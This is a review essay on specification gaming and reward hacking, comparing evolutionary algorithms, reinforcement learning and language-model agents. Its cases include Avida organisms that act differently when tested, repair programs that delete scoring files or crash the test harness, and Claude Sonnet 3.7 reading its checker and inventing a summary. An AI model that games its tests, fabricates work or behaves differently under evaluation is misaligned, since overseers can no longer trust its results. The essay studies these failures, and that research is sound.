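# Specification gaming in evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning and language models: one phenomenon or several?

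## What specification gaming is, and the optimizers compared

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the measure a designer wrote down without achieving what the designer wanted. When the measure is a reward, this behaviour is usually called reward hacking. Researchers have reported it in artificial evolution since the 1990s, later in reinforcement learning, and more recently in language models that write code and use computers.

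Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random will almost never stack two bricks, so they also gave smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, a finished stack earns 1.0 and a grasp earns 0.25. The program counts a grasp whenever the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that a brick gets that high only if the arm is holding it. While they were still designing the reward, however, they calculated the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up.

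### Gaming, failure and plain bugs

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retell the brick story and define gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which did its job by finding a way to get the reward. The specification is any measure or rule that scores the behaviour, such as a fitness function, a reward function, a test suite or an official target.

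*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test that is easier to apply. An action counts as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly.

A poor solution counts as specification gaming only if it scores highly. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only the finished stack, the arm made no progress on the full task, so it failed without gaming the reward. Victoria Krakovna's 2018 list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, likewise includes clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are just suboptimal.

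A bug is not gaming either, unless exploiting it raises the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who evolve programs and robots, and two of them show the difference. In the first, a faulty simulator had disabled the main motor of a robot arm. This did not raise the arm's score, and evolution took five times as long to find a solution, in which the arm swung itself round by whipping its elbow. In the second, a bug did raise the score. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Forces too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, which counted as no stress on plane or pilot, so a controller could get a perfect score by applying an enormous force.

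Specification gaming also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points, though the reward was correct throughout.

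The boundary between specification gaming and solutions that are surprising but welcome is much less clear. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which startled human experts and helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted. People disagree about whether the *system* must also intend to cheat, but the definition doesn't require it.

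### How each optimizer works

An optimizer is a process that searches for high-scoring behaviour. This section compares three kinds, which find loopholes in different ways.

An **evolutionary algorithm** keeps a population of candidates, each of which encodes something such as the settings of a robot's controller or the text of a program. The algorithm copies candidates, changes the copies at random, runs each one and computes its score with the fitness function. It uses the high scorers as parents of the next generation, discards the low scorers, and repeats the process, sometimes for thousands of generations. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose controllers are selected by how far the robot walks before falling. Nothing in the algorithm represents what walking is. If a random change happens to exploit a flaw in the fitness function, the candidate carrying that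 change leaves more copies, and the exploit spreads. Feldt expected his braking problem to need many generations, but suspiciously good solutions appeared almost immediately.

Evolution strategies (ES), a type of evolutionary algorithm suited to neural networks, add random noise to copies of a network's parameters, score each copy, and move the original parameters towards the copies that did best.

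**Reinforcement learning** (RL) usually works on a single agent and gives it feedback as it acts. At step $t$ the agent observes the state of its world $x_t$, and its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses) picks an action $u_t$. The world changes, and the reward function returns a number $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected total reward,

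$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ typically makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest versions the update makes actions that led to reward likelier next time. The Lego arm's policy outputs one definite action instead of a set of probabilities, so a second network learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, and each update nudges the policy towards actions with a higher prediction.

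An evolutionary algorithm typically gives a candidate one score for its whole run. RL can reward a single movement partway through an attempt, which speeds up learning but gives the designer more rewards to get wrong. The agent also has to reach a reward by chance before training can reinforce the behavior that earned it. Popov and colleagues added the intermediate rewards for this reason, and one of those rewards produced the flip.

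A **language-model agent** goes through more stages. Developers first train the model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge, including of how programs and tests work. They then tune it with RL, often on maths and coding problems scored by a verifier, a program that checks solutions. When given a task, the finished model reasons in text, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again.

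That makes two optimizers, one inside the other's product. Training searches over parameters and stops before the task begins. Reasoning searches over possible actions during the task, and it leaves the parameters alone. (Predicting text is an optimization too, but its score has nothing to do with the later task.)

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a reasoning optimizer that found an exploit by reading its scorer. They gave models a folder of small tasks and said that a program, which the models could open, would check the answers. One task was to summarise an article, but the file that should have held it was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the gap, read the checking program, saw that it looked only at the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Blind mutation can't find an exploit this way, and neither can a robot arm making small random joint movements.

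It is hard to say how much of such behaviour comes from training and how much from reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning, and the exploit rate (the share of attempts that involved gaming) rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. But in three of the pairs the earlier model was not a reasoning model, so the comparison changes both optimizers at once. The fourth pair, two versions of the open model OLMo, gives a cleaner comparison because the earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning, and it shows the smallest rise, 32%. Giving a finished model more room to reason raised exploit rates only weakly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate exploits that training reinforced from the general style of reasoning it imparts.

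### One phenomenon or several

So the same description fits a braking controller, a Lego arm and a chatbot with a file system. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), an article on measures that fail once they become targets, examines whether an even wider set of cases share a mechanism or are only superficially alike. The recurrence can be interpreted in two ways.

On the **one-phenomenon reading**, gaming follows from optimizing an imperfect measure, and it makes no difference what does the optimizing. Some of the support is mathematical. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the expected stand-in reward can never lower the expected true reward. Write $\tilde J$ for the first and $J$ for the second. The stand-in is then hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$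 with

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. If the policies form a finite list, a non-trivial unhackable stand-in exists, except in a degenerate case. Neither theorem involves a learning algorithm, which fits the view that specification gaming is one phenomenon. But the theorems establish only that a bad pair of policies exists, not whether a given optimizer ever gets from one to the other.

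Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and call gaming a structural inevitability. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that effort is limited, and that the agent responds to the evaluation. It follows that the agent spends no more effort than it ideally should on whatever the evaluation misses, and usually less. The effect can be small. Suppose, for example, that two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one, at its proper weight. If the agent weighs the evaluation and the designer's real aims equally, it splits its effort 80/20 instead of the ideal 50/50, and total value drops by about 5%. That distortion is real, but too mild to count as a clear hack. The theorem shows that some neglect is inevitable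 under its assumptions, but it doesn't explain extreme cases such as a controller that scores perfectly by wrecking the plane.

On the **several-phenomena reading**, each case has its own mechanism and the cases share only a label. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this about language models alone. It distinguishes training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function favours it from cheating by a trained model on the task it is given. Watching the model is not enough to diagnose the first, because it also depends on the reward that trained the model and the reward the designers wanted. The second might happen without any flawed reward in training. The post suggests that sound rewards could have taught the model persistence, which it then carries too far.

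Many people hold parts of both views. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks, and also finds qualitatively new risks in language models. It lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonymous or closely related terms, although Shah and colleagues define that as something that can happen even when the specification is correct. Because people use the terms this loosely, a shared name is weak evidence that the cases have the same cause.

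The two readings make different predictions, which are best tested by a matched experiment that gives two different optimizers the same flawed measure. If specification gaming is one phenomenon, both optimizers should find the flaw once they search hard enough. If it is several, one may exploit the flaw routinely while the other never finds it, because adding noise to parameters, trying out actions and reading the scorer's code are different ways of searching and reach different solutions.

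The two readings also imply different remedies. If specification gaming is one phenomenon, repairing the measure should protect against any optimizer, and replacing the optimizer should help little. If it is several, some remedies should work on only one kind of system. One candidate is a line that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added to the prompt in the empty-file task, which told models to skip any task they could not solve. Exploit rates fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. There is no way to give that instruction to a population of braking controllers. Similar permission to give up worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test, so the remedy is inconsistent even for language models.

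Krakovna and colleagues expect a stronger algorithm to find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. If gaming is one phenomenon, its rate should increase with the strength of the search and the size of the gap between measure and intention, and the type of optimizer should make no difference once those are equal. The rival prediction is that type and training history still matter after everything else is matched, so that a rate from one family is little guide to the rate in another. A common cause need not produce a high rate. A University of Bonn interview (2023) about the *Dead rats* article affirms a general principle that pushes measures away from their goals, but adds that the push does not always make a measure useless, since forces such as market competition can hold it back.

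### What to ask of each case

Six questions make the cases comparable. The Lego arm shows how they work, and how quickly the answers run out.

- **What did the designers specify?** A height for the brick, as a sign that the arm had grasped it.
- **What did they intend?** A grasp that would lead to a stack.
- **Where did the flaw lie?** A reply beneath the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* separates failures to capture the task in the design from failures in putting the design into practice. Even this simple case is ambiguous. Popov and colleagues describe a wrong reference point, which sounds like a slip in the code. Krakovna and colleagues describe an incomplete idea of stacking, one that forgot to require the brick to be the right way up.
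- **How did the optimizer find the exploit?** Most likely through random exploration, after which the reward reinforced the flip.
- **How often did it occur?** Popov and colleagues give no count. That is typical of published examples, which people tend to collect because they are striking.
- **What stopped it?** Apparently a better reward function. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

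## Simulated creatures and digital organisms under artificial evolution

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published some of the best-known creatures in artificial evolution. Each was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that drove its joints, and bodies and networks evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. Some creatures paddled, some wound through the water like snakes, and some hobbled along on the corners of their blocks. Others cheated, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's page about the video of these creatures, mentions a set of "bloopers" that show their unexpected methods.

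### Walking by falling over

Sims scored his creatures' walking by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

A creature that starts upright can score by falling because it starts with potential energy $mgh$, where $m$ is its mass, $h$ is the height of its centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The fall turns that energy into motion. The creature does no work to get the energy, because the simulator places it upright. If a uniform tower $H$ metres tall topples about its base, its centre moves sideways by $H/2$, so its average horizontal velocity over ten seconds is $H/20$ metres per second. A 20-metre tower would score 1 metre per second without moving a joint, and a 40-metre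 tower would score 2.

Towers are also easy for evolution to reach. One mutation can lengthen a block, and any extra length raises the score. A walking gait scores little until several limbs and the signals that drive them work together.

Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before he measured it. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at its lowest stable height. He still rewarded speed, but a tower now began its ten-second test lying on the ground, so its height no longer gave it an advantage.

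### Swimming on a numerical error

Some of Sims's simulated swimmers gained energy from errors in the physics simulator. The simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and Sims first used Euler's method, the simplest way to do this, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. This works well enough for ordinary motion, but the errors build up when parts move fast. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

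A weight on a spring shows how the error adds energy. Let $x$ be its position and $v$ its velocity, in units that make the mass and the stiffness of the spring equal to 1. Its energy is $\tfrac12(x^2+v^2)$, which stays constant in reality. One Euler step of length $h$ gives

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - hx.$$

If we square both and add them, the terms in $xv$ cancel:

$$x'^2 + v'^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+v^2).$$

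So every step multiplies the energy by $1+h^2$, although no outside force acts on the weight. For a spring that oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$, the factor is $1+\omega^2h^2$, which is why fast twitching gains much more energy than slow paddling. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the weight's energy grows by about 10% in ten seconds at 1 radian per second, and about 21,000-fold at 10 radians per second. In simulated water, drag would limit that growth, but the limb's push against the water also moves the swimmer forward.

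Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. He also had to patch the collision code, because creatures bred for jumping had evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies were more stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. With the longer steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out gave the robots extra energy. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor.

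This case is unusual because the robot's own genome controlled how accurately the simulator ran, so a mutation could raise the score by making the physics less accurate. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the calculation of the time step.

### Two attempts to measure a jump

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes an algorithm that evolves robot bodies and their controllers together, starting from minimal structures. In the jumping experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount, Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced what he wanted, creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that stood still.

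The score did not subtract the starting height of the creature's centre of gravity. A creature 15 cm tall that jumps 7 cm scores roughly 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm if its centre of gravity is halfway up. Any uniform tower taller than 29 cm scores higher without moving.

To fix this, Krčah's second measure scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now earned almost nothing, because its bottom block never left the ground. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and their apparent jumps scored nearly ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, so it scored roughly the length of its pole without jumping.

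The first measure works only if a creature has to move to reach a height, and the second only if it stays the right way up. Both conditions seemed too obvious to write down. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part again at each moment, the somersault earns very little, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air.

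The second exploit is also more elaborate than the first, since the pole-vaulter needed a heavy top, a thin pole and a well-timed kick, while the tower only had to be tall. Krčah's fix removed the easy exploit, but the next one was still easier to evolve than a good jump. The scores alone would have looked like a breakthrough, and he discovered the exploit only by watching the creatures.

### Organisms that stopped when tested

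Charles Ofria's case comes from Avida, a system without simulated physics in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. No fitness function ranks them, but Avida runs an organism faster if it performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives, so that organism leaves more copies.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and faster replication would have confounded the results. His specification was a rule intended to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then began to climb.

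The test environment always supplied the same inputs. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. In an earlier account in Discover (2005), they stopped processing numbers instead. In both accounts, a fast organism looked slow during the test and survived it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in normal life. This helped, but replication rates kept improving, because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a survivor were not tested again and kept the extra speed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that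 would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

In *Discover*, Ofria jokes that the organisms said "Let's play dead" when they found themselves in the test. From the outside it does look like deception, but selection can produce it without any foresight, in two steps:

1. A mutation happens to make an organism stop on certain inputs, including the ones in the test. It looks slow there, so the rule spares it. If those inputs are rare in normal life, stopping costs it little.
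2. A descendant acquires a mutation that makes it faster on other inputs. In the test it stops just as its parent did, so it is no faster than its parent, and the rule spares it too.

An organism that doesn't stop on the test inputs is deleted if it gains the same speed mutation. After enough rounds, nearly all the fast organisms left are ones that do stop. Neither account traces the actual mutations, so this is only a plausible route, but it would explain why replication rates stayed flat for a while before they rose.

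The organisms don't need a goal or any idea that a test exists. They only need to respond differently in the two environments, and the deletions then select for responses that pass the test. The random inputs removed the difference that the organisms had been responding to. But an organism that behaves unpredictably can still pass a single test by chance, and a large population can survive many failed tests.

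### Flaws in the measure and flaws in the simulator

A tower of real blocks would also fall, and a real pole with a heavy head could also swing its foot into the air. The simulated physics was sound in those cases, and the problem was what the researchers chose to measure. The twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots, by contrast, worked only in their simulators. Sims wanted fast swimmers, and his measure would have been reasonable in real water.

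Lehman and colleagues sort their stories along similar lines, into misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that covers machine learning more widely, separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints. It calls the boundary fuzzy and sometimes classifies a case by how the researchers fixed it. The falling towers could then count as a flaw in the environment, since Sims changed the starting conditions but not the score. Asking whether the behaviour would work in reality gives a more consistent answer. Ofria's organisms belong with the flawed measures, because his test sampled behaviour that did not represent the rest of their lives.

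The distinction matters because a more accurate simulator cannot fix a flawed fitness function. Bird and Layzell showed this in 2002, when they evolved circuits on real hardware without a simulator. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady 25 kHz wave. To get the search started, their fitness function also rewarded any output signal, even noise, and it sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds. Dharna and colleagues report that one circuit earned a near-perfect score by working as a radio receiver. It amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves happened to look stable over such a short sample.

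A simulator can need repeated patching, just as a measure can. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model to calculate the energy. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled that out, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

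### Exploits of current simulators

Sims's bugs were specific to the simulator he wrote in the early 1990s, but ready-made physics engines did not end the problem. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt his experiment on ordinary PCs and pointed out deficiencies in the engines then on sale. In 2020 Baker and colleagues published a study of reinforcement-learning agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used engine. Dharna and colleagues describe how the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the arena.

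Dharna and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely discover similar exploits. Their example is a simulated humanoid that glided along on its hips, much as an evolved six-legged robot had flipped onto its back to move without using its feet. This is weak evidence that two separate optimizers find similar exploits, because the humanoid's training method borrowed its search for novelty from evolutionary computation. The researchers had also removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell, to see what would happen.

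The clearest recent report of agents exploiting simulated physics also comes from reinforcement learning. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to operate objects such as cabinets, some of which rebounded or oscillated when the arm touched them. It found that agents could succeed by exploiting these artefacts even when the motion was physically implausible.

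Engineers increasingly train robots inside neural networks that have learned to predict physics, which gives an optimizer new errors to exploit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained walking policies in several such networks and then ran them in a conventional physics model. A policy trained in the publicly released network earned a return of 2.07 there and fell in 10% of episodes in the physics model. Policies trained in three rebuilt networks earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell in every episode in the physics model. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but each return comes from a different simulator, so the higher returns might only mean that high returns were easier to earn in the rebuilt networks.

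Current physics engines still make errors that add energy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can that a robot had placed in a basket. The PhysX engine registered the can as inside the basket wall and threw it out, raising its speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step. Something similar happened to Cheney's robots at the ground, but here the error spoiled a good performance, and nothing had learned to use it.

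Evolutionary roboticists still plan for both kinds of flaw. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), researchers evolved small wheeled robots that could signal to each other. They identified the exploitation of simulator flaws as a risk and checked each component of the simulated robot before using it. They also kept the fitness function simple, scoring only the time robots spent over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made the signal part of the objective.

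The most direct check is to build the winning designs. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents designed robots from standard parts to cross obstacles in MuJoCo. The researchers built 15 designs that had passed in simulation, and none crossed the real course in 44 tries. The simulator had made the task far too easy. For example, its friction pins could hold 24.5 newton-millimetres, while real ones could hold only 4.5. After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality.

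These failures don't prove that the agents exploited the simulator, because a design can depend on an overly strong pin even if nothing searched for that error. But keeping only the designs that pass favours those that the errors help, so some designs are likely to pass only because of errors, even without a deliberate search for loopholes. The search must still be good enough to find designs that pass. Nehme and colleagues gave random search and a genetic algorithm the corrected simulator, the full set of parts and the same number of simulations as the agents, and neither passed any task.

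## Evolutionary program repair judged by a test suite

Few researchers who watched simulated creatures fall over or play dead counted how often it happened, but there is better data on automated program repair. A repair tool searches for a patch that makes a faulty program pass its tests. The test suite is therefore the specification, and researchers can check afterwards whether the patch fixed the bug.

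### How GenProg works

GenProg does this by evolution. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, give it a faulty C program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass, and they represent behaviour that the repair must preserve. GenProg then works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It changes only statements that the failing test executes, and rarely or never those that a passing test executes too.
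2. It creates 40 variants of the program by mutation. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swaps two statements. GenProg never writes new code, because its designers assume that a program with a mistake in one place probably handles a similar situation correctly in another.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes the fitness.
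4. It selects half the population, favouring high scorers, and recombines them in pairs by exchanging everything after a randomly chosen point. It then mutates the results and repeats the cycle.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after 10 generations. If it has found a patch, it strips out every change that makes no difference to the tests.

Let $p$ be the number of originally passing tests that a variant passes, and $n$ the number of originally failing tests that it passes. Le Goues and colleagues used

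$$\text{fitness} = p + 10n.$$

A faulty program that passes five tests and fails one scores 5, and a full repair scores 15. A variant that passes the test the original failed but fails the other five scores 10. GenProg would not accept this variant as a repair, but it is more likely to become a parent than an unchanged copy of the program.

Le Goues and colleagues were aware of the danger. Their running example is a web server that an attacker can crash with a malicious request. A variant that ignores all requests would avoid the crash, so they add a test that fetches an ordinary page. But such tests protect only the behaviour they exercise.

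### Three exploits

Lehman and colleagues describe three cases of program repair. In the first, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether each number in the output was no larger than the next. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, but a human programmer would have taken that requirement for granted.

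In other experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the right answer, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give a perfect score to that program and all its peers. A single deletion was enough to produce all these scores, and selection did not favor the program that deleted the files, since it scored no better than the others.

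In the third story, researchers had limited processor time to stop runaway computations, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit, though a limit on elapsed time would have caught it.

Researchers eventually got working repairs in all three cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding the behaviour. But Lehman and colleagues don't report how many runs went wrong in these ways.

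### How many patches were real repairs

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. The study won a bronze award for "human-competitive" work, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

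Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches and those of two later tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search. AE searches deterministically and tries to recognise equivalent patches. Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. The table also includes Kali, their own tool, which can only remove functionality.

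| Tool | Search | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | Random | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | Deterministic | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | Deterministic, removal only | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

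More than half of the reported repairs failed the tests they were supposed to have passed, because the code that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image. Of GenProg's 155 reported libtiff patches, 137 were implausible.

The script that tested PHP, a programming language, was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy. A patch could therefore break PHP so badly that the test script crashed, and GenProg would record a pass. As with the deleted files, a candidate could interfere with the program that scored it. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible.

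The patches that did pass their tests were mostly wrong as well, because the tests checked too little. Qi and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the only test that uses a feature is the one that exposes its bug, so deleting the feature makes the test pass. Some patches left programs without basic functions, such as decompressing non-zero files. One removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run arbitrary code.

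Only 5 of GenProg's 414 reported patches were correct, so about 99% were false repairs. That percentage leaves out the runs that found no patch, so it isn't an exploit rate for all of GenProg's runs. The patches are also far from independent, because many are attempts to fix the same bug. Counted by bug, 53 of the 55 reported successes were false.

### A tool that can only delete

Since nearly all the plausible patches amounted to a deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well a tool could do by deletion alone. Kali can make an "if" condition always true or always false, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug. It therefore has fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the other tools.

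Kali found plausible patches for as many bugs as AE did and for more than GenProg or RSRepair did. It also found at least as many correct patches as each of the three. Kali searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to choose the file.

Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. All four tools correctly fixed one bug in Python that Python's own developers had fixed by deleting an "if" statement. Le Goues and colleagues had similarly defended some of GenProg's earlier deletions. One patch removed a directory server's handling of long tags, which limited it to 127 kinds of tag. They considered this acceptable because only about 30 were in use.

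The result was similar in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on 224 bugs. Together they patched 47 bugs, including 12 that all three patched. Qi and colleagues cite its manual check of 42 patches, of which only 8 were undoubtedly correct.

### Tests the tools had not used

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by hand. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease*, checked patches more mechanically, by holding some tests back from the repair tools. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a beginners' C course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a program generated most of the other from the instructor's solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to find a patch, and Smith and colleagues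 then ran the patched program on the other suite.

Every patch passed all the tests used to find it, but the median GenProg patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which uses random search instead of evolution, did about as well, with a median of 75% and a mean of 72.1%. (Smith and colleagues call it by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair.) AE had a median of 50% and a mean of 64.2%.

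Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, because the patch fits the tests used to find it and fails to generalise. Overfitting was worse when the tools had fewer tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, both GenProg and RSRepair were more likely to break its held-out tests than to fix them.

In one example of overfitting, GenProg had to repair a student's program for finding the median of three numbers, this time using the six generated tests. The second number is smaller than the first in only one of those tests, where the inputs are 2, 0 and 1 and the median is the third number. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patched program passed all six tests, but it gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, for which the student's faulty program had correctly given 6.

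The students' own final programs overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in overfitting between the students and the tools. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, but they knew how many their programs had passed, and their grade depended on that number.

### How much evolution contributed

GenProg, RSRepair, AE and Kali search in different ways but produced much the same false repairs with the same tests, so evolution was clearly not necessary. The weak tests explain most of the false repairs. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that work out a patch by logical analysis of the program, which is harder to attribute to anything the search methods share.

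But GenProg was hardly evolving on most of these bugs. Each bug usually had a single failing test, which a variant either passed or failed, so selection could not reward partial progress. Qi and colleagues point out that a genetic search can easily turn into a random one under these conditions. Comparing GenProg with RSRepair is therefore close to comparing two random searches, and it provides little evidence about cases like Sims's towers, where every extra bit of height raised the score.

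The tools also had similar edits available. GenProg and RSRepair can only delete existing statements or copy them elsewhere, and most bugs need something else. Another repair tool, SPR, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could produce only 3 of those patches. Prophet, which prefers patches that resemble successful human ones, correctly fixed 14 bugs from the same set. So weak tests make false repairs possible, but the search affects whether a tool finds a false repair or a real one first.

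Kali's lead over GenProg is also less certain than it appears in the table. Kali ran with the faulty test scripts repaired, but GenProg's original runs used the faulty versions, so a GenProg run could stop at a broken patch before finding a plausible one.

Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with repaired scripts, but at the same time they added a new test for each kind of false patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. The better specification stopped the gaming, as the one-phenomenon reading predicts, but it didn't produce any repairs. Similarly, when only the finished stack earned a reward, the Lego arm stopped gaming but didn't stack the bricks. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried adding automatically generated tests for 224 Java bugs and found that these could change a patch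 but were not effective at correcting a wrong one.

### Program repair with language models

Repair research has since largely moved to language models, which can write new code instead of rearranging existing code. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* that larger models usually repair more bugs, although CodeLlama, a model tuned for code, consistently beat a larger general-purpose model on several benchmarks.

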